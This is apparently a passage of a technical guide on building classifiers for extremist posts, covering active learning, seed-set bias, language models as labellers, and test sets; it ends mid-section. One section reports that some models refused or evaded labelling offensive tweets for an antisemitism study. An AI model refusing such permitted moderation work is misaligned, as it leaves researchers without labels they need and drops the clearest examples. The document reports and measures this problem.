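### OpenAI's moderation pipeline

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that OpenAI built in 2022 to detect sexual, hateful, violent and other unwanted text in the use of its language models. It selected texts for labelling in three parallel streams: a random sample, texts that scored above a threshold for some category, and texts with scores closest to 0.5. The researchers changed the mixture over time, depending on which categories most needed improvement.

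To test the approach, researchers trained a classifier on 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. The researchers then repeated the experiment, choosing the texts to label at random.

| Category | Share with random selection | Share with active selection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
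| Hate that threatens or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 times |
| All hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 times |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 times |
| Any unwanted category | 3.4% | about 40% | 12 times |

Threatening hate is probably the category closest to extremism, and it shows that examples of a very rare class remain hard to find even with active selection. A batch of 2,000 texts selected this way would contain about 13 examples, compared with fewer than one in a random batch. Annotators were looking for eight categories at once, so a project devoted to threatening hate could probably have found more. In every category, the classifier improved more with active selection than with random selection.

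### When active learning helps least

The benefit of active learning depends heavily on how rare the target class is in the posts the program can choose from. In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) simulated active learning on 20,000 Wikipedia comments, 5% of which were abusive. They started with 20 comments chosen using keywords and added 50 at a time. Uncertainty selection reached a macro-F1 of 85.5 with at most 2,000 labels, while training on all 20,000 gave only 80.7. One reason is that uncertainty selection kept choosing abusive comments, which made the training set more balanced. It beat random selection at every level of abuse tested, and its advantage was larger when abuse was rarer.

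In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tested four methods of choosing which German TikTok comments to label for hostility to immigrants. A language model had already discarded comments unrelated to immigration, and about 22% of the comments in the test set were hostile. With up to 530 labels, none of the four methods reliably beat random selection. If a team can first filter its collection to a similar proportion of extremist posts, random selection from what remains may be good enough. But filtering by subject would rarely raise the proportion that high.

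### A seed set that covers only part of the target class

Keyword searches find the parts of the target class that use the keywords, and it can be hard to predict which parts those are. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) gives the example of a search for news about contraception. Articles that use the term "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives, even though the term looks precise. Someone who relied on it would get a one-sided seed set without realising.

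Their study, from October 2026, tests whether active learning can correct such a bias. The main experiment used 39,488 social-media comments, with hate speech against religious groups as the target class. In the training data, 424 of 31,587 comments (1.34%) belonged to this class. The 100-comment seed set contained 50 examples of hate against Muslims and 50 comments outside the target class. It included no hate against Jews, Christians, Hindus or four other groups, and the program had no information about which group a comment attacked.

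The program selected 100 comments for labelling in each of ten rounds, and the final classifier learned from 1,100 labelled comments. Silcock and Löwe compared random selection with eight other methods and repeated every experiment 25 times with different random choices. They ran the same comparison on news articles. The target class there was world news and sport, which together made up 1% of the collection, and the seeds included world news but no sport.

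The table gives average results, in per cent, for six of the nine methods. BADGE combines uncertainty with diversity. The balanced version of discriminative selection takes half of each batch from posts that the classifier predicts are positive.

| Selection method | Hate: recall on other religions | Hate: recall on Muslims | Hate: F1 | News: recall on sport | News: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
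| Random | 17 | 49 | 13 | 56 | 41 |
| Uncertainty | 2 | 10 | 6 | 90 | 73 |
| Core-set | 16 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 69 |
| BADGE | 10 | 22 | 12 | 91 | 71 |
| Discriminative | 55 | 53 | 16 | 91 | 63 |
| Discriminative, balanced | 37 | 34 | 18 | 91 | 67 |

The bias hardly mattered on the news articles, because sports articles are easy to recognise once a classifier has seen a few. With every method except random selection, the classifier recognised roughly nine in ten sports articles, and uncertainty selection had the best F1.

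On hate speech, uncertainty selection recovered only 2% of the hate against other religions, compared with 17% for random selection and 55% for discriminative selection. A classifier can raise its recall on every group by flagging more comments, so Silcock and Löwe also compared recall on the missing groups with recall on Muslims. Random selection left a wide gap between the two, which discriminative selection eliminated.

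They explain the failure of uncertainty selection much as in the example of the jihadist post. A classifier trained on hate against Muslims labels hate against other groups as harmless with high confidence, so uncertainty selection rarely picks it. This is probably part of the reason, but judging by their own counts, it doesn't seem to be all of it. Uncertainty selection picked 69 hateful comments, and 39% of them, about 27, attacked other religions. A random selection of 1,000 comments would contain only about eight attacks on other religions, yet random selection produced a classifier that recognised them better.

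The classifier trained with uncertainty selection was also poor at recognising hate against Muslims, even though its seed set included examples. When the seed set covered all the religions, the classifier still found just 5% of the hateful comments. Training mostly on borderline cases therefore seems to have harmed the classifier in general, separately from any bias in the seed set.

Discriminative selection picked 101 hateful comments, 94 of them against other religions. This is surprisingly many, because the method should in theory make the labelled set resemble a collection in which hate is rare. The experiments do not show why this happened, or why core-set selection, which also selects unfamiliar posts, did no better than random selection.

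Precision on hate speech stayed below 20% for every method. For discriminative selection, the F1 of 16 and overall recall of 54% imply a precision of roughly 10%, so about nine in ten flagged comments were not hate speech. Such a classifier could help choose posts for annotators to read, but it is too imprecise to remove posts automatically.

### Why overall scores hide the gap

The usual overall score is

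F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is precision and R is recall on the whole target class. Large groups dominate it. Suppose a test set contains 90 neo-Nazi posts and 10 jihadist ones, and two classifiers each flag 100 posts. The first catches 81 neo-Nazi posts and no jihadist ones. The second catches 72 neo-Nazi posts and 9 jihadist ones. Both have a precision, recall and F1 of 81%, although the first misses every jihadist post.

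The same thing happened in the hate-speech experiment, where BADGE's F1 of 12 was not significantly different from the best score of 18, but its recall on the missing religions was less than a fifth of that of discriminative selection. Kirk and colleagues reported only overall scores, so we can't tell from their results whether uncertainty selection found kinds of abuse that the keywords had missed. The abuse in their datasets was also mostly explicit.

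A real team can't calculate recall on a group it doesn't know about, but it can at least record the ideology and target of every extremist post it labels. If 90% of the positives after three rounds come from one movement, the team should look for other movements before labelling more posts from that one.

### What two datasets cannot show

Bias in the seeds mattered on only one of Silcock and Löwe's two datasets, and two datasets are too few to establish why. They suggest that the classifier's precision may explain the difference. More than half of the unlabelled news articles it classified as positive were positive, compared with about 10% of the comments in the hate-speech task. This would also explain why balancing each batch helped less on hate speech, since most of the comments chosen for the positive half were negative. Extremist posts are probably closer to the hate-speech task, because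 the boundary is vague and the classifier is likely to be imprecise, but this is a guess from a single example.

The seed sets were also more one-sided than most real ones, because a keyword search for extremist content would normally find posts from several movements, in unequal numbers. The test set contained only 63 hateful comments about the other seven religions, including one about Mormons, so the results for individual groups are very noisy. The study used one small classifier, English text and a single budget.

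Extremist content is also likely to be rarer than the positives in Silcock and Löwe's study, which made up around 1% of the news articles. At the 0.1% assumed for a general platform, discriminative selection would have many more unfamiliar but harmless posts to choose from. Even on the news articles, it selected only 83 positives, compared with 219 for uncertainty selection. The result is a good reason to use discriminative selection for some of the labels, but not to rely on it alone.

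### Using clusters to spread the labels

Clusters offer another way to stop a selection rule from concentrating on one kind of post. In *D-CALM*, Hassan and Alikhani divide the unlabelled posts into ten clusters and give more labels to clusters in which the classifier makes more mistakes. If Aᵢ is the classifier's accuracy in cluster i and N is the size of the batch, the cluster receives

N × (1 − Aᵢ) / Σⱼ (1 − Aⱼ)

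labels. The program then splits each cluster into that many smaller ones and picks the most uncertain post in each. With a batch of 50 and two clusters, accuracies of 90% and 60% would give them 10 and 40 labels.

One test of the cluster method used a dataset of hate speech labelled by target. After one round, ordinary uncertainty selection had picked an average of more than 25 posts attacking Jews and fewer than five attacking people of colour. The cluster method doubled the number attacking people of colour and led to fewer errors on those posts. This supports using clusters to spread out the labels, though every text in the dataset was hateful, so the test didn't involve finding rare posts among harmless ones. The method also needs a separate labelled set to estimate the accuracy in each cluster. A team that is just starting won't have one, but it could give every cluster an equal number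 of labels instead.

### Starting without a seed set

Some methods select the first batch with no labels at all. Yuan, Lin and Boyd-Graber (2020), in *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling*, look for text that surprises a language model, meaning text to which the model gives a low probability. The surprise of a word w in a sentence x is

−log P(w | x)

Using natural logarithms, a word's surprise is 0.7 if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 6.9 if the probability is 0.001. The method, called ALPS, calculates the surprise for a random 15% of the words in each sentence and turns the results into a list of numbers. It then uses k-means to group the lists into as many clusters as the number of sentences to be chosen for labelling, and picks the sentence nearest the centre of each cluster. Clustering prevents it from choosing only the strangest sentences.

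On news articles and film reviews, classifiers trained on these sentences were more accurate in the early rounds than those trained on sentences chosen by BADGE or by clustering ordinary embeddings. None of the datasets had a target class anywhere near as rare as extremist posts. Like a search for outliers, the method might pick up a substitution such as "skypes" but would probably miss a dog whistle. If 0.1% of all posts were extremist and the method made them ten times as common in the batch, a batch of 100 would still contain only one on average.

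Brangbour, Bruneau and colleagues (2022), in *Cold Start Active Learning Strategies in the Context of Imbalanced Classification*, tested using clusters to choose the first posts to label for a rarer class. They used 10,000 tweets posted around Houston at the time of Hurricane Harvey, about 6% of which said whether the user was in a flooded area. The program clustered the tweets and sampled the first batch from the densest and best-separated clusters. It then spread each label to similar tweets and chose the tweets with the most uncertain estimated labels to be labelled next.

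When the program treated tweets in the same cluster as similar, it did no better than random selection. When it used each tweet's nearest neighbours instead, it found more than 60% of the relevant tweets after 2,500 labels, about three times as many as random selection found. Weighting the choice by cluster quality made the results worse. The nearest-neighbour advantage may be somewhat inflated, because a classifier supplied most of the "true" labels, and classifiers tend to give similar tweets the same label. The result is still consistent with the earlier argument against using clusters as labels.

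Searching the nearest neighbours of labelled posts is most useful once a team has found at least one example of each kind of extremist post. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) describes a method that limits the candidates for labelling to the nearest neighbours of items already labelled. On a large image collection, the method found about 74% of the positive examples while labelling about 0.31% of the data. It worked less well for concepts whose examples formed several separate groups. Extremism is probably such a concept, because neo-Nazi and jihadist posts share little vocabulary.

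*Active Covering* (2021) deals with separate groups by sampling at random until it has an example from each, then repeatedly choosing the unlabelled item closest to any known positive. That order makes sense, but random sampling finds extremist posts too slowly. If one movement accounts for 0.02% of a collection, 1,000 random posts have an 82% chance of containing none of its posts.

A team should probably start with a seed set drawn from several imperfect sources, such as keyword matches, posts from known communities and posts flagged by existing classifiers. A language model can label some of the first examples.

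### A budget for 2,000 labels

The table divides 2,000 labels between seeds, five rounds of active learning and a random sample. Each round has 200 labels: 80 for likely positives, 40 for uncertain posts and 80 for exploration, which here means discriminative selection. The shares of extremist posts are assumptions, which a team should replace with its own figures after the first few days.

| Use of the labels | Posts | Assumed share extremist | Expected extremist posts |
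|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds: keyword matches | 200 | 6% | 12 |
| Seeds: extremist forums and known accounts | 200 | 25% | 50 |
| Seeds: posts nominated by existing models | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Rounds: most likely positive | 400 | 15% | 60 |
| Rounds: most uncertain | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Rounds: exploration | 400 | 7% | 28 |
| Random sample | 400 | 0.1% | 0.4 |
| Total | 2,000 | 9% | about 180 |

The keyword figure comes from the earlier keyword-rule example, and the forum figure comes from Hemphill's estimate for Stormfront. The figures for nominated, likely and uncertain posts are guesses.

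The exploration figure depends on the team first narrowing the collection to political and religious subjects. If these make up a tenth of all posts and include nearly all the extremist ones, prevalence rises to almost 1%, close to the conditions that Silcock and Löwe tested. In their test, discriminative selection found roughly eight times as many hateful comments as random selection would have. With the same improvement here, about 7% of the selected posts would be extremist. Without the filter, labelling 400 posts might yield only three extremist ones.

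Around 180 positives is far more than the two expected in 2,000 random posts, but well short of the 500 suggested at the start. Finding 500 at the same rate would take about 5,600 labels. The rate could rise as the classifier improves, or fall as the easy examples run out. Labelling 2,000 posts at a minute each takes about 33 hours, or twice that in total if a second person reads every post.

The seeds need limits so that no single source dominates. The team might accept at most 20 posts per keyword or account, and make sure each ideology in the codebook appears. It should also include harmless posts from the same forums and with the same keywords, for the reasons given earlier. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) warns that over-representing some classes in the first labelled set can introduce bias.

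After each round, the team should compare how many extremist posts each rule found and which movements they came from. If exploration finds a kind of post missing from the seeds, annotators can read its 20 or so nearest neighbours before the next round, using labels set aside for likely positives. If the likely positives all come from one movement, some of the labels set aside for them should go to exploration.

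The team should first draw the random sample from the whole collection, and keep it out of training if it will be part of the test set. A random sample of 400 posts has a 67% chance of containing no extremist posts, so it is too small to measure recall. It does show what ordinary posts look like, including those outside the political and religious subjects. The dataset should also record how the team selected each post. Statistical methods for correcting a classifier's bias require every post to have had a known chance of selection, but a keyword search gives many posts no chance.

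## Language models as first labellers

A team that can afford only 2,000 human labels can have a large language model label many thousands more. The model needs no labelled examples, only a written policy that describes the target class. This is probably the quickest way to start when no labelled data exists, but some of the model's mistakes follow patterns that are hard to notice.

### Labelling from a written policy

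The team gives the model a prompt containing the policy, the post and a question such as "Does this post meet the definition? Answer yes or no." A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so the team can often get a score as well as an answer:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Researchers call this zero-shot labelling because the prompt contains no labelled examples. A few-shot prompt includes some.

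Like clustering, zero-shot labelling needs no labels for the task, but the model is given a policy that defines what to flag. If the team adds a rule that quoting a slogan to condemn it doesn't count, a model that follows instructions well should flag fewer posts by critics, whereas k-means can't use such a rule. The model's training text also includes news reports and encyclopedia articles about extremism, which help it connect the wording of a policy with the wording of a post.

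The usual workflow has five steps:

1. Turn the codebook into a policy that the model can apply to one post at a time.
2. Have the model label a trial batch in more than one way, for example under two wordings of the policy.
3. Have experts read the posts whose labels disagree.
4. Revise any rule that caused the disagreements, and repeat the trial.
5. Label a larger collection and train a smaller classifier on the result.

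The last step saves money. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) paid up to 49 dollars to label 4,000 posts with Gemini 3.5, or about 1.2 cents per post. At that price, labelling 500,000 posts would cost about 6,000 dollars, compared with 250,000 dollars for three human readings of each. But labelling a single day's 375 million tweets and retweets would cost over four million dollars, so a platform needs a cheaper method for everyday use.

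### Comparing two wordings of a policy

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a small model that labels posts under whatever policy the user supplies. They prepared its training data with a method they call "binocular labeling":

1. Write a policy by hand, with a definition, a list of what counts, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples.
2. Have a language model reword the policy as much as possible without changing its meaning, and tidy the result by hand. The researchers used Claude 3 Opus.
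3. Label a collection of posts under the reworded policy, then label the same posts under the original. The researchers used SafetyKit, a moderation tool based on GPT-4.
4. Set aside the posts whose two labels match. Read the others, and keep whichever label follows the original policy more faithfully.
5. Revise the policy to remove the ambiguities that these posts exposed. Repeat the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

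The researchers then wrote stricter and looser versions of each policy, so the same post could break one version and comply with another. They trained a version of Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on posts paired with these conflicting policies and the resulting labels. Since no single idea of "hateful" fitted all the labels, the model could predict them only by using the wording of each policy.

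The table compares the F1 scores of CoPE and GPT-4o, in per cent.

| Test set | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, researchers' own set | 91 | 87 |
| Hate speech, public dataset (Ethos) | 84 | 84 |
| Incivility | 90 | 75 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 |

CoPE's advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table. The labels in the researchers' own test sets seem to come from the same process as the training labels, which would favour CoPE. On the public dataset, which other people had labelled, the two models tied. That is still a good result for CoPE, which runs on a single graphics processor and is, by the researchers' estimate, about 1% of the size of the largest models.

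They did not test extremism. They also avoided rules that require a reader to infer an author's intentions, and many definitions of extremism require this. A team could partly avoid this problem by replacing "intends to promote the group" with something visible in the text, such as "praises the group or urges others to join it".

A more serious problem for detecting coded language is that nobody reads the posts that the model labels the same way under both wordings. Suppose a collection of 10,000 posts contains 100 extremist ones, and 40 of these use codes that the model does not recognise. If the model labels all 40 harmless under both wordings, no expert reviews them, and the final labels can identify at most 60 of the 100 extremist posts.

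Checking a random sample of the posts that the model twice labelled harmless would help only slightly, because a sample of 250 would contain about one of the missing 40. The team should therefore also check agreed labels on the posts most likely to contain coded language, such as those with documented code words or from known extremist accounts.

### Sending confusable examples to experts

In August 2025, Google described another way to decide what experts should read, which it had developed for screening advertisements. According to a blogger's summary, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025), a language model first labels a large pool of examples. Google then uses clustering to find similar examples that received opposite labels. Experts label these, Google trains the model further on their labels, and the cycle repeats until the model's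 agreement with the experts stops improving.

After five or six rounds, 250 to 450 expert labels had replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, a reduction of roughly 200 to 400 times. The figure of 10,000 in the title is the largest reduction in Google's production systems. A model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with experts 55% to 65% better than before. Google changed both how it selected examples and who labelled them, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the selection.

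This is a sensible use of clustering, because the clusters are only used to choose what people read. But coded posts, unlike most advertisements, don't have to make sense to the general public. If the model labels a coded post and all its neighbours as harmless, there is no overlap, so no expert sees the post. Binocular labelling can miss coded posts in the same way.

### Instructions or examples

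A team could also show the model past decisions instead of rules. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches on posts from the social network Bluesky. One prompt contained Bluesky's policy, about 3,000 words of definitions, reasons and detailed rules. Another contained ten posts for each type of violation and ten safe posts.

Two of the researchers labelled every test post, and a third settled their disagreements. Of 1,000 random posts, 2.7% broke the rules. The table gives the results for those posts as percentages.

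| Model | Policy: precision | Policy: recall | Policy: F1 | Examples: precision | Examples: recall | Examples: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55 | 67 | 60 | 53 | 67 | 59 |
| Gemma 4 | 42 | 67 | 52 | 31 | 92 | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31 | 58 | 41 | 27 | 88 | 42 |

Bluesky's own moderation had an F1 of 22 because it caught only 12% of the violations. With about 27 violations in the sample, catching or missing one changes recall by nearly four percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

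The detailed rules mattered more than the short definitions. Adding the rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The best examples were typical ones, whose embeddings lay closest to the average for their label. Choosing the examples most similar to each post made the models flag far too many posts, probably because the examples all came from posts that Bluesky had moderated, so even a harmless post appeared alongside dozens of violations that resembled it.

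Examples also cost 2.7 times as much as the written policy with Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6. A team with no labelled posts should therefore start with a detailed policy and add a few examples later for borderline cases the policy doesn't resolve.

Ready-made safety models can perform worse than the general models they are based on. Llama Guard 4, which its developers trained to detect unsafe prompts and chatbot answers, had an F1 of only 14 on the random posts. The general model it was based on scored 44 when given Bluesky's policy. The same policy raised Llama Guard's score only to 24.

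Bluesky's rules cover nudity and rudeness as well as threats and intolerance, so these results may not carry over to extremism. If they did, Gemini 3.5 would find 67 of the 100 extremist posts in a collection of 100,000, and would also flag about 1,500 harmless ones. Its flags would be too imprecise for training labels but very useful for finding seeds, because annotators who read only the flagged posts would find an extremist post in about every 24, instead of every 1,000.

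### Libraries of decided cases

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, built a system called CaseLaw that relies entirely on past decisions. They work for Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote, and tested the system on posts that stir up hostility between men and women. It works as follows:

1. Twenty experienced moderators label the first cases in five rounds. Reviewers recheck a random 10% of each round, and the moderators redo the work unless agreement exceeds 95%.
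2. For each new post, a language model writes a structured description that includes the most suspicious phrases, the main claim and the topic.
3. The program finds the 16 cases whose descriptions have the most similar embeddings. Each case votes for its own label if it is similar enough, and the label with the most votes wins.
4. If no case is similar enough, a person decides.

When the policy changes, moderators using CaseLaw relabel the affected cases in its library instead of retraining a model. In one test, new policy exceptions changed the correct label of 20% of the posts. CaseLaw's average precision across four risk levels fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, while that of a model trained on labelled posts fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. However, the trained model seems not to have been retrained on the new labels, which CaseLaw's library included.

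The system needs a large library. Its average F1 was 64.0% with 1,000 cases, 72.3% with 5,000 and 83.8% with 40,000. F1 fell to 69.5% when three-quarters of the 40,000 cases had a near-duplicate in the library. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, recall on the worst-performing label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. An extremism library would be far more imbalanced than that unless the team limited the number of harmless cases.

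The researchers had also used 100,000 annotated posts to train the model that writes the descriptions. A case library is therefore a poor way to start a project that has no annotated posts, but recording the reason for each expert decision from the beginning would make one easier to build later.

CaseLaw also did well on comments from r/braincels, a Reddit forum for incels, with a precision of 87.9% and a recall of 90.3%. Lu and colleagues used the dataset's existing labels but don't explain what those labels mark, so this isn't clear evidence that the system can detect extremism.

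Their tests also show that recent general models can be inconsistent. When GPT-6.1 Sol described each post five times, the five most similar cases varied for 11.6% of the safe posts and 7.6% of the unsafe ones. A team should record the model version and prompt behind every label, and label some posts repeatedly to see how often the answer changes.

### Tests on extremist vocabulary

In *IYKYK*, the experts and seven language models judged the same candidate in-group words from Stormfront and an incel forum. The best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 64.4% on Stormfront words and 80.0% on incel words.

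The gap between the two forums' scores is misleading, because 46% of the incel candidate words were correct but only 13% of the Stormfront words were. A program that accepted every candidate would score about 63% on the incel list and 23% on the Stormfront list, so the model improved on that baseline much more for Stormfront. Without the easily recognised words that contain common parts such as "-cel", the best incel score was 71.0%.

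A prompt with the experts' full instructions, including the forum's name and ideology, raised F1 by about ten percentage points compared with a bare definition of in-group language. Adding posts that contained the word increased recall but usually lowered precision. The researchers suggest that the models classified more words as in-group language because the prompt stated that the posts came from the forum.

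Example posts helped Llama 3.3 much more when it had to explain what a word meant. With only the definition of in-group language, it explained 44.7% of the incel words correctly, and with ten posts per word it explained 90.3%. On Stormfront words it reached only 73.5% with ten posts, probably because the forum uses more acronyms and symbols, which are hard to work out from context. Even ten posts can miss a word's in-group meaning. For example, "apache" can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten example posts were about helicopters.

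Such mistakes can change a post's label. In one incel post, "going ER" meant committing a mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger, but Llama 3.3 explained it as extreme emotional distress. A model making this mistake while labelling could treat praise for a murderer as a remark about mental health. Including documented terms in the prompt, with both their innocent and hidden meanings, should prevent some of these errors.

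These results are weak evidence about the best current models. *IYKYK* appeared at a conference in March 2026, but the models it tests, including Llama 3.3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models would probably do better on established words but could still fail on codes coined after their training. The test also covered words rather than whole posts.

Nikolaev and Mattheis's search for extremist web documents is closer to the real task, and it used newer models such as Gemma 4. The models were good at narrowing down a large collection, but only a third of the documents Mattheis checked were extremist, so the models' positive labels were not reliable enough to use without checking.

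### Refusals, quotation and sarcasm

Some models fail to label some of the posts they are given. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets, 17% of them antisemitic. The models used the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, which many governments have adopted. Gemma 3 12B gave no usable answer in about 15% of cases, and three other models failed in 3.5% to 5%. Some of these failures were refusals, while other answers were too long or said only that the tweet was ambiguous.

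People should label any post that a model refuses to label. Models probably refuse most often when a post is very offensive, so dropping those posts could remove some of the clearest extremist examples. For the same reason, a team shouldn't treat a refusal as a "harmless" label.

Patel and colleagues reduced refusals by Llama 3.1 8B to 0.07% with a prompt that divides the task into five steps:

1. Break the tweet into parts.
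2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotation and news reporting.
3. Decide whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
4. Compare the tweet with the definition.
5. Judge the author's attitude to Jewish people.

The prompt also made labels more accurate. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 of 0.66 when the researchers ran it 30 times and took the majority answer, compared with 0.57 using simpler prompts. On an earlier version of the dataset it scored 0.73, slightly better than the 0.70 of GPT-3.5, an older model that other researchers had trained on about 22,000 labelled examples.

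The researchers then removed one step at a time. Checking for sarcasm and criticism, separating promotion from awareness, and judging the author's attitude helped most. Removing the explicit comparison with the definition improved most models, although the definition stayed in the prompt. For an extremism policy, these results support asking about the author's stance separately, as human annotators would.

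Patel and colleagues also examined 260 tweets for which all eight models gave the same wrong answer. Offensive language, tone or stereotypes caused 28% of these errors, mostly in harmless tweets that the models flagged. Quotations and news-style reports accounted for another 25% and mostly led the models to miss antisemitic tweets. Sarcasm caused 6%, though some sarcastic tweets were counted under other headings. One of these mocked a conspiracy theory by pretending to be shocked that George Soros might not control all Jews, and every model labelled the tweet antisemitic.

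Some of the errors had simpler causes. The models flagged tweets about the baseball player Kiké Hernández because his nickname resembles a slur. In other cases the human annotators had seen images, links or replies that the models had not, so better instructions alone wouldn't have helped.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B on short incident reports instead of posts. GPT-4o recognised 97.6% of the antisemitic incidents in one collection with a basic prompt, but only 90.8% when the prompt also defined the terms. Adding definitions raised the share of harmless reports that Llama 3.2 flagged from 1.6% to 13.4%.

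Definitions were more useful for telling types of incident apart. For GPT-4o, they raised the average F1 on types that mainly involve speech, such as antisemitic tropes, from 56% to 67%. Labelled examples helped more with types that mainly involve actions, such as vandalism. A longer prompt isn't always better, so a team should try each change on a few hundred posts that people have already labelled.

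### Mistaking "you" for hostility

Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found a much less obvious bias in recent models. The study uses 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had labelled for toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 called the sentence "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you".

The table gives the share of non-toxic comments that Haiku and a single crowd worker wrongly flagged.

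| Labeller | Comments without "you" | Comments with "you" four or more times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12% | 51% |
| One crowd worker | 6% | 10% |

Haiku flags too many comments in general, which is part of the problem, but a stricter threshold would not fix the bias. When Yue set all seven models in the study to flag as many comments as the crowd did, every model still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more such words at least three times as often as those with none.

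The bias was large enough to reverse a research finding. Toxicity falls slightly with each level of replies in a thread according to the crowd's labels, but rises according to Haiku's, because people address one another more often in deeper replies. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply answered made the false trend stronger, so more context doesn't necessarily correct this kind of error.

An overall agreement score would not have revealed the problem. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100, it agreed with the crowd better than Gemma 3 did (kappa 0.31 versus 0.26), but Haiku's labels, unlike Gemma's, produced the false trend.

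Yue studied toxicity, and the bias may be weaker for extremism. If it carries over, counter-speech would be especially likely to be mislabelled, because people who argue with extremists often address them directly. A team can test for this by rewriting some harmless posts with "they" in place of "you" and checking whether the labels change.

### How errors pass into the trained classifier

A classifier trained on a model's labels learns to predict those labels, including the wrong ones. Let r(x) be the true probability that a post like x is extremist. Let t(x) be the share of extremist posts like x that the language model labels extremist, and f(x) the share of harmless posts like x that it labels extremist. With enough training data, the classifier's score approaches

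P(labelled extremist | x) = t(x) × r(x) + f(x) × (1 − r(x))

If the error rates are the same for every kind of post, the mistakes do limited damage. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.05, scores run from 0.05 to 0.8 instead of from 0 to 1, but posts that are more likely to be extremist still get higher scores.

Errors that depend on a post's content are much worse than random ones. Suppose the language model labels 80% of ordinary extremist posts and 5% of ordinary harmless posts as extremist, but wrongly gives that label to 60% of posts that quote a slogan to condemn it. A classifier trained on these labels will give a post condemning the slogan a score of about 0.6. An ordinary post with a 50% chance of being extremist will score only 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.43, so the classifier will rank the harmless post above one that may really be extremist. Labelling another million posts with the same model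 won't correct this error, because the classifier will only learn to reproduce it more precisely.

Yue measured unequal error rates, with f at 0.12 for comments without "you" and 0.51 for comments that used it many times. Yue did not train a classifier on these labels, but the formula suggests that one would learn much of the same bias.

Voting among several language models removes only errors that the models don't share. All eight models in the antisemitism study were wrong about the 260 tweets, so a unanimous vote would have given the wrong labels with apparent certainty. Combining keyword rules whose mistakes are not independent has the same problem. Testing the classifier on labels from the same language model would also hide the errors, because copying them would raise its score.

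The best protection is to have experts label a separate sample of each kind of post the classifier has to tell apart, including quotations, news reports, jokes and replies. Each sample should include posts on which the models agree. If the experts overturn many labels in one group, the team can revise the policy or leave the models' labels for that group out of training. It can then train the classifier on the remaining model labels first and the human labels last. In the contract study by Zhang and colleagues, training in this order worked better than training on human labels alone.

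### Synthetic examples

A language model can also write posts to fill gaps in the dataset, for instance when the team has found only three examples from a particular movement. This avoids copying anyone's personal data, but synthetic examples can be too easy, as the study by Halevy and colleagues illustrates.

The two collections of incident reports contained only antisemitic incidents, so Halevy and colleagues needed harmless reports for comparison. They chose 12 ordinary events, such as a Passover meal and a Jewish folk dance class, and had GPT-4o write short news articles about them set in different places. GPT-4o then classified its own articles and didn't wrongly flag any. This shows that it doesn't treat every mention of Jewish people as antisemitic, but not that it can correctly classify a post that quotes an antisemitic slogan to criticise it. Halevy and colleagues checked 30 of the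 articles and caution that differences in style could have affected the result.

Training on such a dataset would be riskier than testing on it. All the antisemitic reports were real and all the harmless ones were synthetic, so a classifier could score well by recognising GPT-4o's style. This is another form of the source confound that affects labels taken from forums. The linguists working with Riabi and colleagues also noticed that synthetic extremist posts tend to contain stereotyped keywords. In addition, a language model can't be relied on to supply codes missing from its training data.

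Synthetic examples are probably most useful in pairs that differ only in the author's attitude. A model could rewrite a real post that praises a banned group so that it condemns the group in nearly the same words. It could also turn a real post criticising the group into one that supports it, so that both classes contain synthetic text. An expert should check each pair, because a careless rewrite could leave the label wrong. The dataset should also mark every synthetic post. A few dozen pairs could teach a classifier that a slogan alone does not decide the label. The pairs should stay out of the test set, which has to represent what people actually post.

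## Measuring a classifier when extremist posts are rare

A test set is the labelled posts that a team keeps out of training and uses to measure the finished classifier. Teams usually make one by shuffling their labelled posts and setting aside a tenth or a fifth of them. For an extremism classifier, this gives scores that are far too high because the labelled posts came from keyword searches, known forums and active learning. Extremist posts are much more common among them than on the platform, and often easier to recognise.

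### How much the choice of test set matters

In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) measured the difference on Nigerian Twitter. They trained most of their classifiers on about 4,000 tweets found with keywords and active learning. The table gives average precision (the ranking measure used earlier for lists of in-group words) as a percentage. The researchers pooled the roughly 2,000 high-scoring tweets from ten classifiers.

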